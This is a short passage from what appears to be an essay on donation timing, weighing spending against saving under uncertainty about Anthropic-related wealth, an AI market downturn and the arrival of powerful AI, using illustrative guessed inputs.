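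Suppose a donor is unsure whether the Anthropic money will arrive (m = 0.75) or the AI boom will end first (m = 1.8), and gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving within the year. At a 5% return, saving the next dollar is better if the chance of the new money arriving is below about 70%. These inputs are guesses, and a donor who thinks powerful AI is closer should spend more. But the calculation shows why large donors can reasonably spend quickly on groups with a clear need while selling some of their AI shares and keeping the proceeds for a bad year. Donors who expect the boom to continue have the least reason to hold cash, so they would be the worst prepared if it ended.
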